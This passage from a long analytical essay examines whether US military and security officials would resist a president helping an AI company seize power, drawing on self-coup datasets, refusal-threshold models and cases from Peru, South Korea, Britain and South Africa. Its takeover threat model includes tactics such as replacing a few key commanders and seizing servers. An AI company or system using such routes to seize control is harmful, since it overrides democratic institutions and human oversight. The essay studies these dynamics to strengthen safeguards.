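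Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised ‘disobedience’ to service members argued in appeals* reports that Bailey also said retirees who wanted to speak as Kelly had could resign their commissions. Judge Florence Pan objected that the military academies teach cadets the same rule about illegal orders. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) found two of the three judges unsympathetic to the government, and Foretek (2026), in *Judges Clash On Whether Kelly Urged Order Disobedience*, expected a split decision. The appeal was still pending in mid-September and Leon's order was in force, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

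The administration has continued to threaten some of the six over other remarks. In November 2026, a federal prosecutor in Texas wrote to five Democrats, including Slotkin. She had said she hoped congressional investigations would send a "deterrence message" to people who associate with Trump, and he suggested this could be a civil-rights crime, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Elissa Slotkin, DOJ attorney clash in latest dispute over oversight remarks*.

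So far the grand jury and the courts have protected the six lawmakers. But forty-one retired officers told Leon that many veterans were already staying out of public debate for fear of reprisals. Retired generals and admirals are among the few people serving officers might trust to tell them an order is illegal. A president helping an AI company seize power would benefit from their silence even if he lost every case against them. Serving officers who spoke as Kelly did would have much weaker protection, because *Parker v. Levy* applies to them.

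### How far replacement reaches

The active-duty force of roughly 1.3 million has about 850 generals and admirals. A president can replace the most important of them within a few months, but not the colonels, pilots, sergeants and network technicians who carry out their orders. Training a military pilot takes years, and a new technician needs a security clearance and time to learn the system. Unless the company's AI could do their work, the president would have to rely mostly on people he hadn't chosen.

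Refusal is more likely to stop a task that needs many people at once. Suppose a takeover of the government's payment systems needs 20 engineers, and each is 90% likely to cooperate. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A president could improve the odds of success by finding spare engineers or dividing the work into compartments. Clearing a street is easier to staff, because a commander can choose a willing battalion from many.

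Replacing top commanders also influences the officers below them. A colonel who sees a general lose his command for giving unwelcome advice will probably expect worse for refusing an order. He may also assume that the new general has already agreed to the plan, so objecting would only end his own career. Changing promotion lists has a slower effect. A source told CBS that officials had disproportionately removed Black and female officers from the lists. That suggests a preference about who leads the military rather than a test of obedience, but a president could use the same power to block colonels who asked too many questions.

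Presidents also misjudge the people they choose. Trump picked Milley and Esper, and Bush appointed Comey and Goldsmith, who opposed his surveillance program. These men had supported most of their president's policies, but that didn't show how they would respond to an order they considered illegal. The surest way to find out is to ask, but if a president asked a dozen generals whether they would help an AI company shut down Congress, any one of them could expose him.

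### What loyalty costs

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a ruler choosing a minister who may later have to decide whether to side with a plotter. A competent minister is better at judging whether the plot will succeed, and so whether betraying the ruler would benefit him. A ruler who fears betrayal may therefore prefer a less able minister. Their model concerns dictatorships, but an elected leader backing an AI company's seizure of power would have a similar reason to avoid generals who were good at judging when the leader was about to lose.

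In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared the armies of North and South Vietnam, and those of Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. She found that armies fought worse when their leaders promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and kept commanders from talking to each other, all of which make a coup harder. Iraq's army improved late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls.

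The American evidence comes from civilian agencies. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared the grades that the George W. Bush administration gave to federal programs. Controlling for differences between the programs, it found that those run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career officials. But the grades measure competence only roughly, and appointees aren't necessarily chosen for loyalty alone.

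These drawbacks might not stop a seizure of power, because a general who would lose a war against China may still be able to surround the Capitol. More troublingly, Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020) found that poor performers may have a motive to take part in repression. It studied more than 4,000 Argentine army officers who served around the time of the last dictatorship. Those who had done poorly at the military academy were more likely to join the intelligence unit that ran much of the repression, apparently because it offered a way to rescue their careers. A president who wanted legislators detained might therefore start with colonels who had been passed over for promotion.

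Incompetence would probably matter more after the seizure, when the president and the company would have to keep paying pensions, running air traffic control and commanding forces abroad. Loyal but mediocre officials would make more mistakes at this work. But the president would already have removed the officers who could have stopped him, and the mistakes might not lead to their reinstatement.

### Independent legal advice

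If a president can dismiss the lawyers as easily as the generals, soldiers need advice from someone he can't dismiss. Federal law already forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent advice that judge advocates give commanders and that the top military lawyers give the service chiefs, but it doesn't protect the lawyers from being dismissed.

Congress could give the top military lawyers fixed terms and let the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. This would make it harder to fire a lawyer for an unwelcome opinion, but also harder to remove a bad lawyer. The Supreme Court has also become hostile to limits on the president's power to remove officials. A milder law would require the president to give Congress his reasons before firing one of these lawyers. Such a law already covers inspectors general, and Trump ignored it when he began firing them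 in January 2025. A judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

Israel's chief military lawyer is a military officer but takes guidance on legal questions from the civilian attorney general, not from the army's chief of staff. This protects the lawyer from pressure by generals. In the United States, the same arrangement would give little protection from the president, who can fire the attorney general as well.

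Soldiers can also consult lawyers outside the government through the Orders Project. These civilian lawyers know military law, and no president can fire them. They can help a soldier who has a few days to decide, but they can't see classified plans or answer thousands of calls in an afternoon.

Advising soldiers before a crisis avoids some of these problems. Congress could require the services to teach every unit a short list of orders that are illegal in almost any circumstances, such as orders to detain legislators to prevent a vote or to send troops to polling places. A president could fire the lawyers who wrote the list and order the services to withdraw it, but the soldiers would already have learned it, and many would wonder why he wanted it withdrawn. The list wouldn't cover orders whose legality is unclear, such as an order to open a network to the company's staff.

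## Why do some security forces abandon a leader who breaks the constitution?

A president can replace his top generals, but he still depends on thousands of officers he didn't choose. When elected leaders in other countries have broken their constitutions, some of these officers have obeyed and others have refused. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress in April 1992 with tanks around the building and stayed in office for eight more years. Pedro Castillo, a later president of Peru, announced in December 2022 that he was closing Congress too, and his police escort arrested him the same afternoon.

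### How often self-coups succeed

The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright compile a dataset of coups called Colpus. They count a self-coup attempt when a sitting leader takes or sponsors illegal action against others in the government, such as judges or legislators, to gain power or stay in office longer. In Asia Times in December 2024, they listed 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, and more than four in five had succeeded. Ordinary coups, in which soldiers or officials try to remove the leader, succeed about half the time.

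Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, found a much lower success rate for presidential democracies.

| Source | Kind of government | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Wright, since 1945 | Led by elected leaders | 46 | More than 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, 1951–2021 | Presidential democracies | 7 | 2 |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, 1951–2021 | Parliamentary democracies | 2 | 2 |
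| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, 1951–2021 | Dictatorships | 21 | 18 |

The small number of cases probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Four of the nine attempts in democracies succeeded. If those nine were a random sample, which they aren't, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 73%, and Chin and Wright's figure is above that range. The two teams seem to count different things. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count coercive attacks on a legislature or court. Chin and Wright also include interference with elections and attacks on opposition parties, and only a quarter of the attempts on their list involved an emergency declaration. In *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024), Arthur Goldsmith counted 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022 and set aside another 90 incidents that didn't fully meet his criteria. He notes that scholars disagree about where and when self-coups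 have happened.

A president who sent troops to the Capitol on behalf of an AI company would be making the kind of attempt Pion-Berlin and colleagues counted, so their lower figure is probably the better guide to an open breach. Neither figure is much help in judging a gradual transfer of power by contract. Chin and Wright exclude power grabs that follow legal procedure, so their data wouldn't include a president who acted only through valid contracts and statutes.

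Both datasets also leave out most of the leaders who asked their generals for support, were refused and gave up. The leaders who went ahead usually had some reason to expect success, so the average president's chances are presumably worse than either figure suggests.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military support decides the outcome. In the democracies they studied, every leader who shut down another branch of government had the support of the armed forces, and all but one of those who failed lacked it. The exception was President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, who entered the legislature with armed soldiers in February 2020 to demand approval of a loan. He backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him a few days later. Whether he failed is debatable, because his party won a majority the next year and replaced the judges.

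But the military may also abandon a leader because he is already losing. In Ecuador in 2005, the army withdrew its support from President Lucio Gutiérrez only after Congress had voted to remove him. In Gambia, troops from neighboring countries forced out President Yahya Jammeh, who had refused to accept an election defeat. Crediting these outcomes simply to the country's own officers is misleading, because we also need to know what made the officers think the leader would win or lose.

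### Betting on the winner

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly try to end up on the same side as everyone else. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others do and so has to guess what that will be. On this view, the side with the most tanks or the most popular cause can still lose if officers expect it to.

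Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups. According to War on the Rocks, most told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they joined the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and a sense of responsibility for their soldiers. The second reason has merit, because an officer who backs the losing side can get his men killed or start a civil war.

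A plotter therefore tries to convince officers that the outcome is already settled, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes this as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. High-ranking plotters succeed more often, according to Singh's theory because other officers readily believe that a top general has the army's support.

Singh studied coups against sitting leaders, but his argument probably applies even more strongly to a president who breaks the constitution. The president outranks every general, he can speak to the whole country at any time, and officers are used to seeing other officers obey him. A colonel who had heard only the president's announcement would reasonably expect his colleagues to go along with it.

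One weakness of Singh's evidence is that officers were explaining their choices long afterward, and "I wanted to avoid bloodshed" is more comfortable to say than "I agreed with the plotters". His theory also doesn't easily explain why anyone refuses first. If everyone expects the president to win, an officer who cares only about joining the winner will never be the first to resist him. Somebody has to refuse for another reason, such as conscience or knowing something the others don't.

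### When refusing is the safer choice

Singh's argument can be turned into a simple calculation. Let q be the officer's estimate of the chance that the attempt will fail. Let L be what he loses by refusing if it succeeds, and P the penalty he pays for obeying if it fails. He should then expect to lose (1 − q) × L by refusing and q × P by obeying, so refusing is the safer choice when

q > L / (L + P)

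Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 10, because the president would end the officer's career and perhaps jail him, and that P is 6. The officer then refuses only if he thinks the attempt has more than a 62.5% chance of failing. If he expects a pardon, P might fall to 2, and he would need to be more than 83% sure that the attempt will fail. Expecting a pardon would therefore lead the same officer to obey in many situations where he would otherwise refuse.

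Conscience changes the result a great deal. If obeying would make the officer feel guilt equivalent to a loss of C, whether or not the attempt succeeded, the threshold becomes (L − C) / (L + P). With the original numbers and a C of 3, it falls from 62.5% to about 44%. If C is above 10, he refuses even when he is certain the president will win.

Each officer's estimate of whether the attempt will fail also depends on what other officers do. Suppose five commanders will refuse once they put the chance of failure above 25%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 83% respectively. They all start with an estimate of 30%, and each public refusal raises it by 15 percentage points. The first commander refuses immediately, which raises the estimate to 45%, so the second refuses too, and so on until all five have refused. If the president had replaced the first commander with one whose threshold was 35%, nobody would have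 refused, even though the other four commanders were the same.

This is why a president might gain a lot by replacing only a few officers. It also shows a drawback of slow-rolling. An officer who secretly stalls may delay his own unit, but nobody else knows he has refused, so their estimates don't change.

### Officials who do as little as possible

In practice an official can also carry out an order halfheartedly. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, built a model of this choice. A ruler picks a policy, which may be legal or illegal, and a large number of officials then decide at the same time how much effort to put into it. Leaving aside what the official thinks of the policy itself, his payoff from an illegal order is

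Π(e) − T(ē) × K(e)

Here e is the official's effort, and Π(e) is the reward for that effort minus the burden of making it. K(e) is the punishment he would suffer if someone later held him to account, which rises with his effort. T(ē) is the chance that someone does hold him to account. It falls as ē, the average effort of all the officials, rises, because a ruler whose officials work hard is more likely to stay in power and protect them.

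Each official raises his effort until the extra reward for doing a little more would equal the extra expected punishment. The same officials, under the same law, can settle on very different amounts of effort.

For example, take two invented formulas that fit the model, Π(e) = e − e²/2 and K(e) = 10e². The official's best effort then satisfies 1 − e = 20 × T × e, where T is the chance of punishment he expects. He chooses an effort of 0.1 if he thinks that chance is 45%, and 0.5 if he thinks it is 5%. Now suppose the chance really is 45% when officials' effort averages 0.1, and 5% when it averages 0.5. If everyone expects the others to make little effort, everyone makes little effort, and the ruler is likely to fall. If everyone expects the others to work hard, they all work five times as hard, and the ruler probably survives.

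A ruler who expects officials to stall on illegal orders may stay within the law, because a legal policy they carry out properly can serve him better than an illegal one they barely attempt. Dragu and Polborn therefore think law can restrain a government in two ways. Officials may fear later punishment, and they may use a well-known rule to predict what other officials will do. The second effect can matter more, but it works only if punishment is at least possible.

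The model assumes that officials can tell when an order is illegal. Dragu and Polborn have in mind basic human rights, such as the ban on torture, which a ruler can't redefine to suit himself. But a president helping an AI company could present his orders as emergency measures and attach a lawyer's opinion. Some officials would believe the opinion, and those who didn't would find it harder to predict how many of their colleagues would obey.

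The punishments in the model can also backfire, because an official who has already broken the law for a ruler has a strong reason to keep that ruler in power. Threatening to prosecute officials probably works best before they have done anything serious, or if they can still escape punishment by changing sides.

### Six attempts compared

The table compares six well-known attempts by what officers knew, who spoke first and whether any court or legislature had ruled.

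| Attempt | What senior officers knew beforehand | First prominent response | Court or legislative ruling | What the armed forces did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, April 1992 | Top commanders had agreed to it | The armed forces announced their support | Legislators later named another president, whom the army ignored | Closed Congress |
| Guatemala, May 1993 | Accounts differ | The Constitutional Court and the human rights ombudsman opposed it | The court annulled the president's decree within a day | Went along, then abandoned him after a week |
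| Tunisia, July 2021 | Senior officers sat with the president as he announced it | Large crowds celebrated | No constitutional court existed to rule | Closed parliament |
| Peru, December 2022 | Apparently very little | Ministers resigned and judges called it a coup | Congress removed the president within about two hours | Refused to support him |
| Brazil, late 2022 | The president discussed a plan with the three service chiefs | None, because he never announced it | The electoral court had already declared his opponent the winner | The army and air force chiefs refused |
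| South Korea, December 2024 | A few commanders had planned for it | Party leaders opposed it, including the head of the president's own party | The National Assembly voted to end it within three hours | Partly obeyed, then withdrew |

The two leaders who succeeded had arranged visible military support before most people knew what was happening. Fujimori and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, had brought the commanders into the plan before his televised speech. President Kais Saied of Tunisia appeared on video with military and security chiefs beside him when he announced that he was suspending parliament, so ordinary officers had little reason to doubt which side the army would take. When the speaker of parliament tried to enter the building that night, soldiers kept him out.

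Castillo seems to have prepared almost nothing. Facing an impeachment vote that afternoon, he announced that he was dissolving Congress. Peru's constitution allowed this only if Congress had rejected two cabinets, and it hadn't. His ministers began resigning almost at once. The armed forces and police then issued a joint statement refusing to support any breach of the constitution. An officer didn't need to be especially well informed to see that Castillo was going to lose, so refusing to support him didn't require bravery.

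Guatemala is better evidence that a court can influence soldiers. On May 25, 1993, President Jorge Serrano, who feared a corruption investigation, suspended parts of the constitution and dissolved Congress and the highest courts. The Constitutional Court met anyway, annulled the decree, and several days later asked the defense and interior ministries to enforce its ruling. By June 1 the army had told Serrano to leave office. The ruling gave officers a lawful reason to act against him, but the United States had also cut off aid, and business leaders were worried about losing trade. It is hard to say whether the generals would have given the ruling as much weight if the economy had not been under threat.

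Popularity may also matter. Polls suggested that roughly four in five Peruvians supported Fujimori's closure of Congress, and many Tunisians were sick of their parliament. Castillo, by contrast, was unpopular. This doesn't necessarily contradict Singh, since an officer who sees cheering crowds will probably expect the leader to win. An AI company that had just restored the power grid after a cyberattack might also be very popular for a few weeks.

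After Brazilian President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election, he privately discussed with the service chiefs a draft decree that could have kept him in power. The army and air force commanders later told investigators that they had refused, while the navy's commander, Almir Garnier, had offered his support. The Otago Daily Times' *‘Self-coup’ bids inspired by Trump* reported that the federal police had accused Bolsonaro and 36 associates over the plot. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison and Garnier to 24.

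President Bolsonaro of Brazil needed the army far more than the navy, so the navy commander's support wasn't enough. But the public learned about the refusals only much later. If Bolsonaro had gone ahead with only the navy's backing, an army colonel wouldn't have known that his own commander had already refused.

These six cases can't show which of these factors matters most. Advance planning, popularity, early opposition and a quick ruling tended to occur together, and there are more possible explanations than cases to test them. The cases are also famous, and most were chosen because something dramatic happened in a capital city, whereas many self-coups consist of interfering with elections or pressuring judges. Unlike the United States, all of these countries had been under military or authoritarian rule within living memory. Their officers may have worried more than American officers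 would about repeating the past, or found it easier to imagine the army taking sides.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt is the most useful of the six because so many people have since testified about it. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and Yoon could pass little legislation. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, he had put graduates of his old high school into key posts in the military, police and intelligence services. During 2024, the commanders of several elite units met secretly with Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun and sometimes with Yoon.

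At 10:29 p.m. on December 3, Yoon declared martial law, citing a threat from supporters of North Korea. A military proclamation then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. But under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly had 300 members, so 151 votes could end martial law.

Yoon planned to take control of the Assembly before that happened. Police blocked the gates while special forces flew in by helicopter. The helicopters came late, partly because Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations chief in the Capital Defense Command, held up their entry into Seoul's restricted airspace when nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. He was applying an ordinary rule and probably didn't need to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

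Opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey to the Assembly and asked citizens to come and defend it. The leader of Yoon's own party condemned the martial law declaration within the hour. Staff barricaded the Assembly's doors. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park 2026), security officer Park You-soo recalls holding on to two soldiers as they pushed past his colleagues. The Assembly had voted to end martial law by 1:02 a.m., 153 minutes after Yoon's announcement, according to Links' *South Korea*. All 190 members present voted for it, including 18 from Yoon's party.

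The troops began to leave after the vote, though Yoon didn't formally give in until about 4:30 a.m. Before the vote, a captain might have thought he was enforcing a lawful decree. Afterward, he knew that the constitution required the president to withdraw it. Every soldier in the building learned this at the same moment, so he also knew that his colleagues knew it.

The troops' conduct before the vote is harder to judge. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied meaning the legislators. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his general ordered him to remove legislators. Cho also said he told a follow-up force not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Neither officer seems to have said publicly that night that he was refusing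 an order. Meanwhile, other soldiers smashed windows to get into the building.

Many of these people acted as Dragu and Polborn's model would predict. If martial law held, a soldier who went to the Assembly but pushed gently could say he had carried out his orders, and if it collapsed, he could say he hadn't hurt anyone. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to how passively soldiers and police had done their jobs.

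GIGA gives the soldiers less credit. It argues that the attempt failed only because politicians and citizens moved so quickly, and that a less amateurish president might have succeeded with the same commanders. This seems mostly right. The soldiers' reluctance gave 190 legislators time to vote, and it would have achieved little if they hadn't. But the crowd and the staff couldn't have held back special forces who were willing to shoot.

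Yoon's forces had much less trouble at the National Election Commission, where he wanted to look for evidence of election fraud. Troops took control of its buildings, with hardly any protesters in the way and no group of legislators inside preparing to vote. Intelligence units were supposed to seize the commission's data, but a counterintelligence officer later testified that the command's own military lawyers had objected to taking the servers, and that he had told his men to hold back. An AI company trying to take over a government would probably be more interested in servers than in the legislature. South Korea's experience suggests that soldiers sent to seize servers may meet very little public resistance, and that objections from military lawyers may then matter more than protests.

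### The president's bodyguards

Some of Yoon's guards stayed loyal after the soldiers left. The Assembly impeached him on December 14, which suspended his powers, and a court issued a warrant for his arrest on December 31. When investigators came to his residence on January 3, the Presidential Security Service blocked them. The Otago Daily Times reports that the service's head, whom Yoon had recently appointed, arrived with heavily armed men and promised to resist to the death. The police withdrew.

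Twelve days later they came back in much larger numbers, and most of the guards stood aside. By then the head of the service had resigned, and the police had said they would arrest guards who obstructed them and be lenient with those who cooperated. The guards now had more reason to think that Yoon would lose and to fear being punished for helping him, and they could still avoid that punishment by cooperating.

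The guards faced a court's warrant on both occasions, so the warrant alone didn't decide what they did. A judge's order likewise might not be enough to remove an AI company from a government building. The judge would need people willing to enforce it, and the company's protectors would have to believe those people would come back.

### Punishing officers and giving them a right to refuse

In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Kim Yong-hyun got 30 years, and the national police chief got 12. All of them could appeal. Prosecutors separately charged the generals who had sent the troops. The Defense Ministry decorated Kim Moon-sang and Cho Sung-hyun for their conduct that night.

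These sentences should make the next officer more nervous about obeying, but South Korea has not always carried out such sentences. In 1996 a court sentenced the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan to death for seizing power, and he was pardoned the following year. Officers who did nothing wrong may also face consequences. Hwang (2026), in *From privilege to stigma?*, asks whether a degree from the Korea Military Academy, for decades one of the clearest routes to the top of the armed forces, has become a liability.

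South Korea has found it harder to change the law on obedience. Article 25 of its military service law simply requires soldiers to obey official orders from their superiors. In November 2025 the Defense Ministry proposed adding that soldiers could refuse clearly illegal orders without penalty. Opposition lawmakers worried that soldiers would abuse such a right and disrupt the chain of command. The ministry's milder revision of February 2026 would let soldiers raise an objection if they disagreed about an order's legality.

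By June 2026, South Korea's defense ministry was considering letting soldiers object to an order, so that someone could assess it, and then refuse it in certain cases, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. The ministry was also thinking about listing the kinds of orders that soldiers could refuse, such as those connected with illegal martial law. A list would help because soldiers would all know in advance which orders it covered. The objection procedure would be much less useful in an emergency. Yoon's attempt was over in 153 minutes, and an officer who waited two hours for a legal assessment might have received it after soldiers had emptied the chamber.

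Legislators also tried to amend the constitution so that martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours. Yoon's former party boycotted one vote and filibustered another, and the speaker dropped the bill on May 8, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea Parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*. The Assembly did pass a more modest law, which the South Korean newspaper Asia Today reported made education in the constitution and related laws compulsory for troops, to help them recognize an unlawful order. The law also expanded counseling for soldiers, including those traumatized by the night of December 3.

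## What have security agencies done when a leader sided with a company?

Yoon, Fujimori and Castillo broke their constitutions to keep or enlarge their own power. Other leaders have used soldiers, police or intelligence services to get a private firm or businessman something smaller than control of a government, such as the end of a strike or of a criminal investigation. In most of these cases, officials complied with instructions that came from a lawful superior but also served a private interest.

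### The Pullman strike, 1894

The Pullman company, which made and ran railroad sleeping cars, cut its workers' wages during the depression that began in 1893 but didn't lower the rents it charged them in its company town near Chicago. The workers went on strike in May 1894. In late June the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs, supported them by refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars, which stopped much of the rail traffic through Chicago. The General Managers' Association, which represented 24 railroads with lines into the city, wanted federal help to break the boycott.

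Attorney General Richard Olney was sympathetic to the railroads. He had spent decades as a railroad lawyer and director, and one railroad was still paying him a retainer. He appointed Edwin Walker, a lawyer for another railroad, to represent the federal government in Chicago. On July 2 the government obtained a court order that forbade the union's leaders to obstruct the mail or interstate trade. President Grover Cleveland ordered troops into the city the next day, relying on the court order and on the forerunners of the Insurrection Act.

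Governor John Peter Altgeld of Illinois protested that nobody in the state had asked for federal troops and that he had militia ready if local officials needed them. Cleveland replied that the Constitution and federal law allowed him to protect the mail, interstate trade and the work of the courts. Cleveland was probably right about the law, but the railroads had helped create the emergency by attaching Pullman cars to mail trains, so workers who refused to handle the cars also held up the mail.

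The army obeyed, and no unit is known to have refused. General John Schofield, the army's commander, complained that the general in Chicago had scattered his 2,000 or so men in small groups to help marshals and police, but he was objecting to the tactics, not the mission. The federal commission that investigated the strike found that the railroads had selected, armed and paid about 3,600 deputy US marshals, who were railroad employees and federal officers at the same time. An AI company might not need soldiers if a friendly attorney general could make its own guards federal officers.

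The worst violence came after the troops arrived, when crowds burned hundreds of railroad cars. At least a dozen people died in the Chicago area. The boycott collapsed within weeks. Debs went to jail for six months for defying the court order, which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in 1895.

The railroads wanted to defeat a union, not to govern Illinois. Congress kept meeting, and both houses endorsed Cleveland's actions. A soldier in Chicago had little reason to think he was helping anyone seize power, so his obedience is weak evidence that he would have obeyed an order from Cleveland to close Congress. It is better evidence that soldiers will protect a company's business when the president gives them a public reason to do so.

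### BAE Systems, 2006

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud, began investigating claims that the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes to sell military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. According to the High Court's judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008), BAE's solicitors asked the attorney general to halt the investigation in November 2005, arguing that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and almost certainly cost Britain its largest export contract in a decade. BAE has always maintained that the Saudi state approved its payments, which would make them lawful commissions.

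The government's most senior civil servant sent the SFO similar arguments and added that Saudi help against terrorism was at risk. Matthew Cowie, who ran the case, advised that economic and political consequences "must ultimately be irrelevant" to such an inquiry. Britain had signed an anti-bribery convention that bars investigators from considering the national economic interest or relations with another state. In January 2006 the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, and the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, decided to continue the investigation.

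That summer the SFO was about to get access to Swiss bank accounts. Prince Bandar of Saudi Arabia then allegedly threatened Prime Minister Tony Blair's chief of staff, saying Saudi Arabia would cancel a fighter contract and end its intelligence and diplomatic cooperation if the investigation went on. The judges assumed this was true and the government didn't dispute it, but the prince had no chance to give his own account in court.

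Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, pointed out that officials had made the same arguments a year earlier and that none of the consequences they feared had followed. But the British ambassador told Wardle in November that "British lives on British streets were at risk". On December 8 Blair wrote to Goldsmith that intelligence cooperation might collapse, but acknowledged that he couldn't make the decision himself. Wardle ended the investigation on December 14 and said he had given no weight to commercial interests.

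The agency refused in January and gave way in December, although the government cited trade, diplomacy and counterterrorism both times. By December, however, Saudi Arabia had made an explicit threat, and officials were telling Wardle that the danger to British lives was imminent. The High Court accepted that he couldn't independently judge how serious the danger was. A president who wanted to protect an AI company from prosecutors might also get further by warning of an imminent foreign threat than by repeating general arguments about the national interest.

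The intelligence services may not have fully agreed with Blair. In January 2007, Dawn reported that John Scarlett, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had refused to sign up to a government document saying that MI6 endorsed Blair's claim about national security. Dawn's unnamed sources said that MI6 and the domestic service, MI5, had no intelligence that the Saudis intended to end cooperation. According to these sources, the government had only asked the two services whether losing Saudi cooperation would be damaging, and they had replied that it would.

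*‘No dispute’ with MI6 over Saudi corruption probe* reports that Blair said he was "not aware of any unhappiness" among intelligence officers. The World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet, quoted a Foreign Office statement that the agencies had shared others' concerns about the investigation's possible consequences. These accounts are compatible, since an intelligence chief can worry about the consequences of a threat without having evidence that it will be carried out. If Dawn's sources were right, MI6 refused to vouch for the government's claim, but did so about a month after the investigation ended.

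Two campaign groups challenged Wardle's decision and won in the High Court in April 2008. Inner Temple Library's *Regina (Corner House Research and Another) v Director of the Serious Fraud* (2008) reports the court's ruling that the director could stop such an investigation only by his independent judgment and "not in response to a threat by a foreign power". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this in July. According to New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008), the Lords ruled that Wardle had acted within his discretion when he put the protection of British lives first.

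Lord Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise, according to the legal blog Head of Legal. *Opinions of the Lords of Appeal* (Bingham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2008), a summary of the ruling, reports that Baroness Hale was less comfortable. She agreed that Wardle's decision was lawful but did not think it was the only one he could have made.

BAE gained no public powers, and the threat came from a foreign government. The US Justice Department still opened an investigation into the same matters, according to the *Second Witness Statement of Ann Feltham*, a campaigner's evidence to the Lords. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to make false statements and paid a $400 million fine. An American president who called off the FBI would likewise have no power to stop a foreign or state prosecutor.

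### The Gupta family, from 2011

The brothers Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta built computer, mining and media companies in South Africa and went into business with a son of President Jacob Zuma. They wanted contracts from state-owned companies, and they seem to have wanted influence over who ran the government too. Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, told the Zondo Commission, the judicial inquiry into corruption under Zuma, that in 2015 one of the brothers offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand if he would work with them. He refused. Appointing ministers is one of a president's main powers, so the Guptas came closer than the railroads or BAE to exercising public authority themselves.

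The State Security Agency had noticed the family much earlier. Jeff Maqetuka ran it in 2011, with Gibson Njenje in charge of domestic intelligence and Mo Shaik in charge of foreign intelligence. The three men testified to the commission in 2019 that they had begun looking into the Guptas, partly because of a report that the family had told a politician he would become a minister before Zuma told him. They said the minister for state security, Siyabonga Cwele, told them to stop, and that Zuma defended the family when they met him. Cwele denied blocking an investigation.

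Njenje resigned in 2011, and the other two had left by early 2012. They had also quarreled with Cwele about other matters, so the Guptas may not have been the only reason they left. The commission accepted that Zuma and Cwele had stopped the inquiry, and thought the country might have avoided some of the later losses if the investigation had continued. The commission also found that the agency had come to serve Zuma's political interests.

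Protecting the Guptas required very little legal justification. Nobody has produced a statute or legal opinion that supported it, and the chiefs described spoken instructions. A soldier sent to guard a building may want to know what law allows it, but an investigator told to close a file only has to stop working, and few people outside the agency will ever know the file existed. The three chiefs did not testify publicly in detail until about eight years later, after Zuma had resigned and the Guptas had left the country.

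The armed forces also helped the family, apparently without any order from Zuma. In April 2013 a chartered jet carrying guests to a Gupta wedding landed at Waterkloof, an air force base near Pretoria, and police escorted them to the party. Bruce Koloane, the government's chief of protocol, had pressed for the landing and let officers believe that the president wanted it. He later told the commission that Zuma had given him no such instruction. Officials who know that a company's owners are the president's friends may do them favors based only on a rumor that he wants it.

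South Africa's Parliament, courts and press kept working throughout, and Zuma's party forced him out in February 2018. In 2021 the Constitutional Court sent him to prison for refusing to testify before the commission. The Guptas had a great deal of influence over the government, but it could still remove its president, which a company that had seized power would try to make impossible.

### Elon Musk's team, 2025

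The clearest recent American evidence concerns Musk's DOGE team, which, unlike the firms in the other cases, was part of the government. President Trump said publicly that Musk "answers to me" and gave him a formal post as a White House adviser. Musk said he wanted to cut spending and make sure agencies carried out the president's orders. His companies had large federal contracts, but the two court rulings discussed here depended on who had legal authority, not on whether his companies profited.

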